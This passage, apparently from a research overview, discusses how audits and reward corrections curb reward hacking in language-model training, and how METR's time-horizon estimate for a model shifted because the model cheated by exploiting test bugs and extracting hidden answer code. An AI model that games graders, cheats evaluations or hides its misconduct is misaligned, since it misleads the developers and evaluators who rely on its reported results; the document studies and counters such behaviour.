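Random audits worked well in the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, who raised the fines as the audit rate fell. Li and colleagues kept the penalty fixed, so their random audits had too little total effect. When they also tried auditing a random third of the groups and roughly tripling the correction in each audited group, exploits on the programming task fell to below 2% in two of three runs and to 3.4% in the other.

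Scaling up the corrections makes training noisier. On the arithmetic task in which a policy can change the target number, the scaled group corrections also reduced exploits to 2.2% or less, but accuracy on new problems ended 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than under the low-pass rule. Auditing every pass has the same average effect on a given batch but involves no random selection, and it kept accuracy within about two points of the low-pass rule. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the randomness, similar to the earlier result that rare, heavy fines did little for quality.

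Scaling the penalty for single responses causes another problem when the software divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four exploits and four failures, and the audit catches one exploit and gives it a very low reward. The caught exploit has an advantage of −2.42, but the other three exploits still have advantages of +0.59 each. In one run with the division, 19% of late responses were exploits, compared with 0.8% in a run without it.

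Moya and colleagues propose keeping the original rewards and adding a separate push away from the errors that audits find. They prove that a strong enough push makes errors rarer and right answers more common at the current policy. Li and colleagues adapted the method to the arithmetic task, and exploits rose to 64.8% of late responses. They caution that the original guarantee doesn't cover their adaptation, so the result doesn't contradict the proof.

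All of this depends on the stronger check being right, which Li and colleagues assume. If that check has a blind spot, the corrections will push the policy toward it. They also studied models with three or four billion parameters, and for only 40 steps after exploits had appeared.

### What a success count hides

Counting successes can also mislead evaluators of finished models. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. In some tasks, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. It once extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

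| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest could be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removes the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

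A count of passes would have given only the highest figure, with no sign that anything was wrong. METR could calculate the lower figures because it looked at how the model had passed. It also warns that a future model with less visible misconduct might only have learned to hide it better. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### What each method needs

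The methods differ in how much outside knowledge they require.

| Method | What developers need | What it can show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping three or more grades | A judge with stable cutoffs | Show that the pattern of scores has changed |
| Random audits | A trusted second judgment of some responses | Estimate the error rate and correct rewards |
| Audits of groups with few passes | The same judgment, plus each group's pass count | Correct the exploits that training reinforces most |
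| Inspection of responses | Someone, or a model, able to recognize an exploit | Show how an exploit works |

Keeping grades takes little effort if the judge already produces them. An unusual pattern in the grades may reflect real progress, so Cole recommends investigating it by checking known answers, asking an independent judge or reading the responses.

A trusted second judgment can show whether quality has fallen. If 40 of 200 randomly chosen passes are wrong, the error rate among all passes is about 20%, give or take 5.5 percentage points. Targeted audits don't give this estimate because they favor groups where exploits are more likely. Early in the programming runs, 55% to 63% of checks found an exploit under the low-pass rule, which targets groups with few passes, compared with 44% to 46% under random group audits. A developer could use a small random audit to estimate the error rate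 and use the remaining checks on groups with few passes.

Inspection is the best way to find exploits that nobody anticipated, because a second automatic check may share the first one's weakness. Developers can also use what they find to improve training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes regular reviews of what the models did during training, which the developers used to repair the training tasks. An automated grader also set the reward of each confirmed exploit to zero before the software recalculated the group mean. If failures also earned zero, then on a prompt where no attempt passed honestly, this would stop training from reinforcing the exploit but would not discourage it. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, though this is the developer's own figure and excludes exploits the grader missed.
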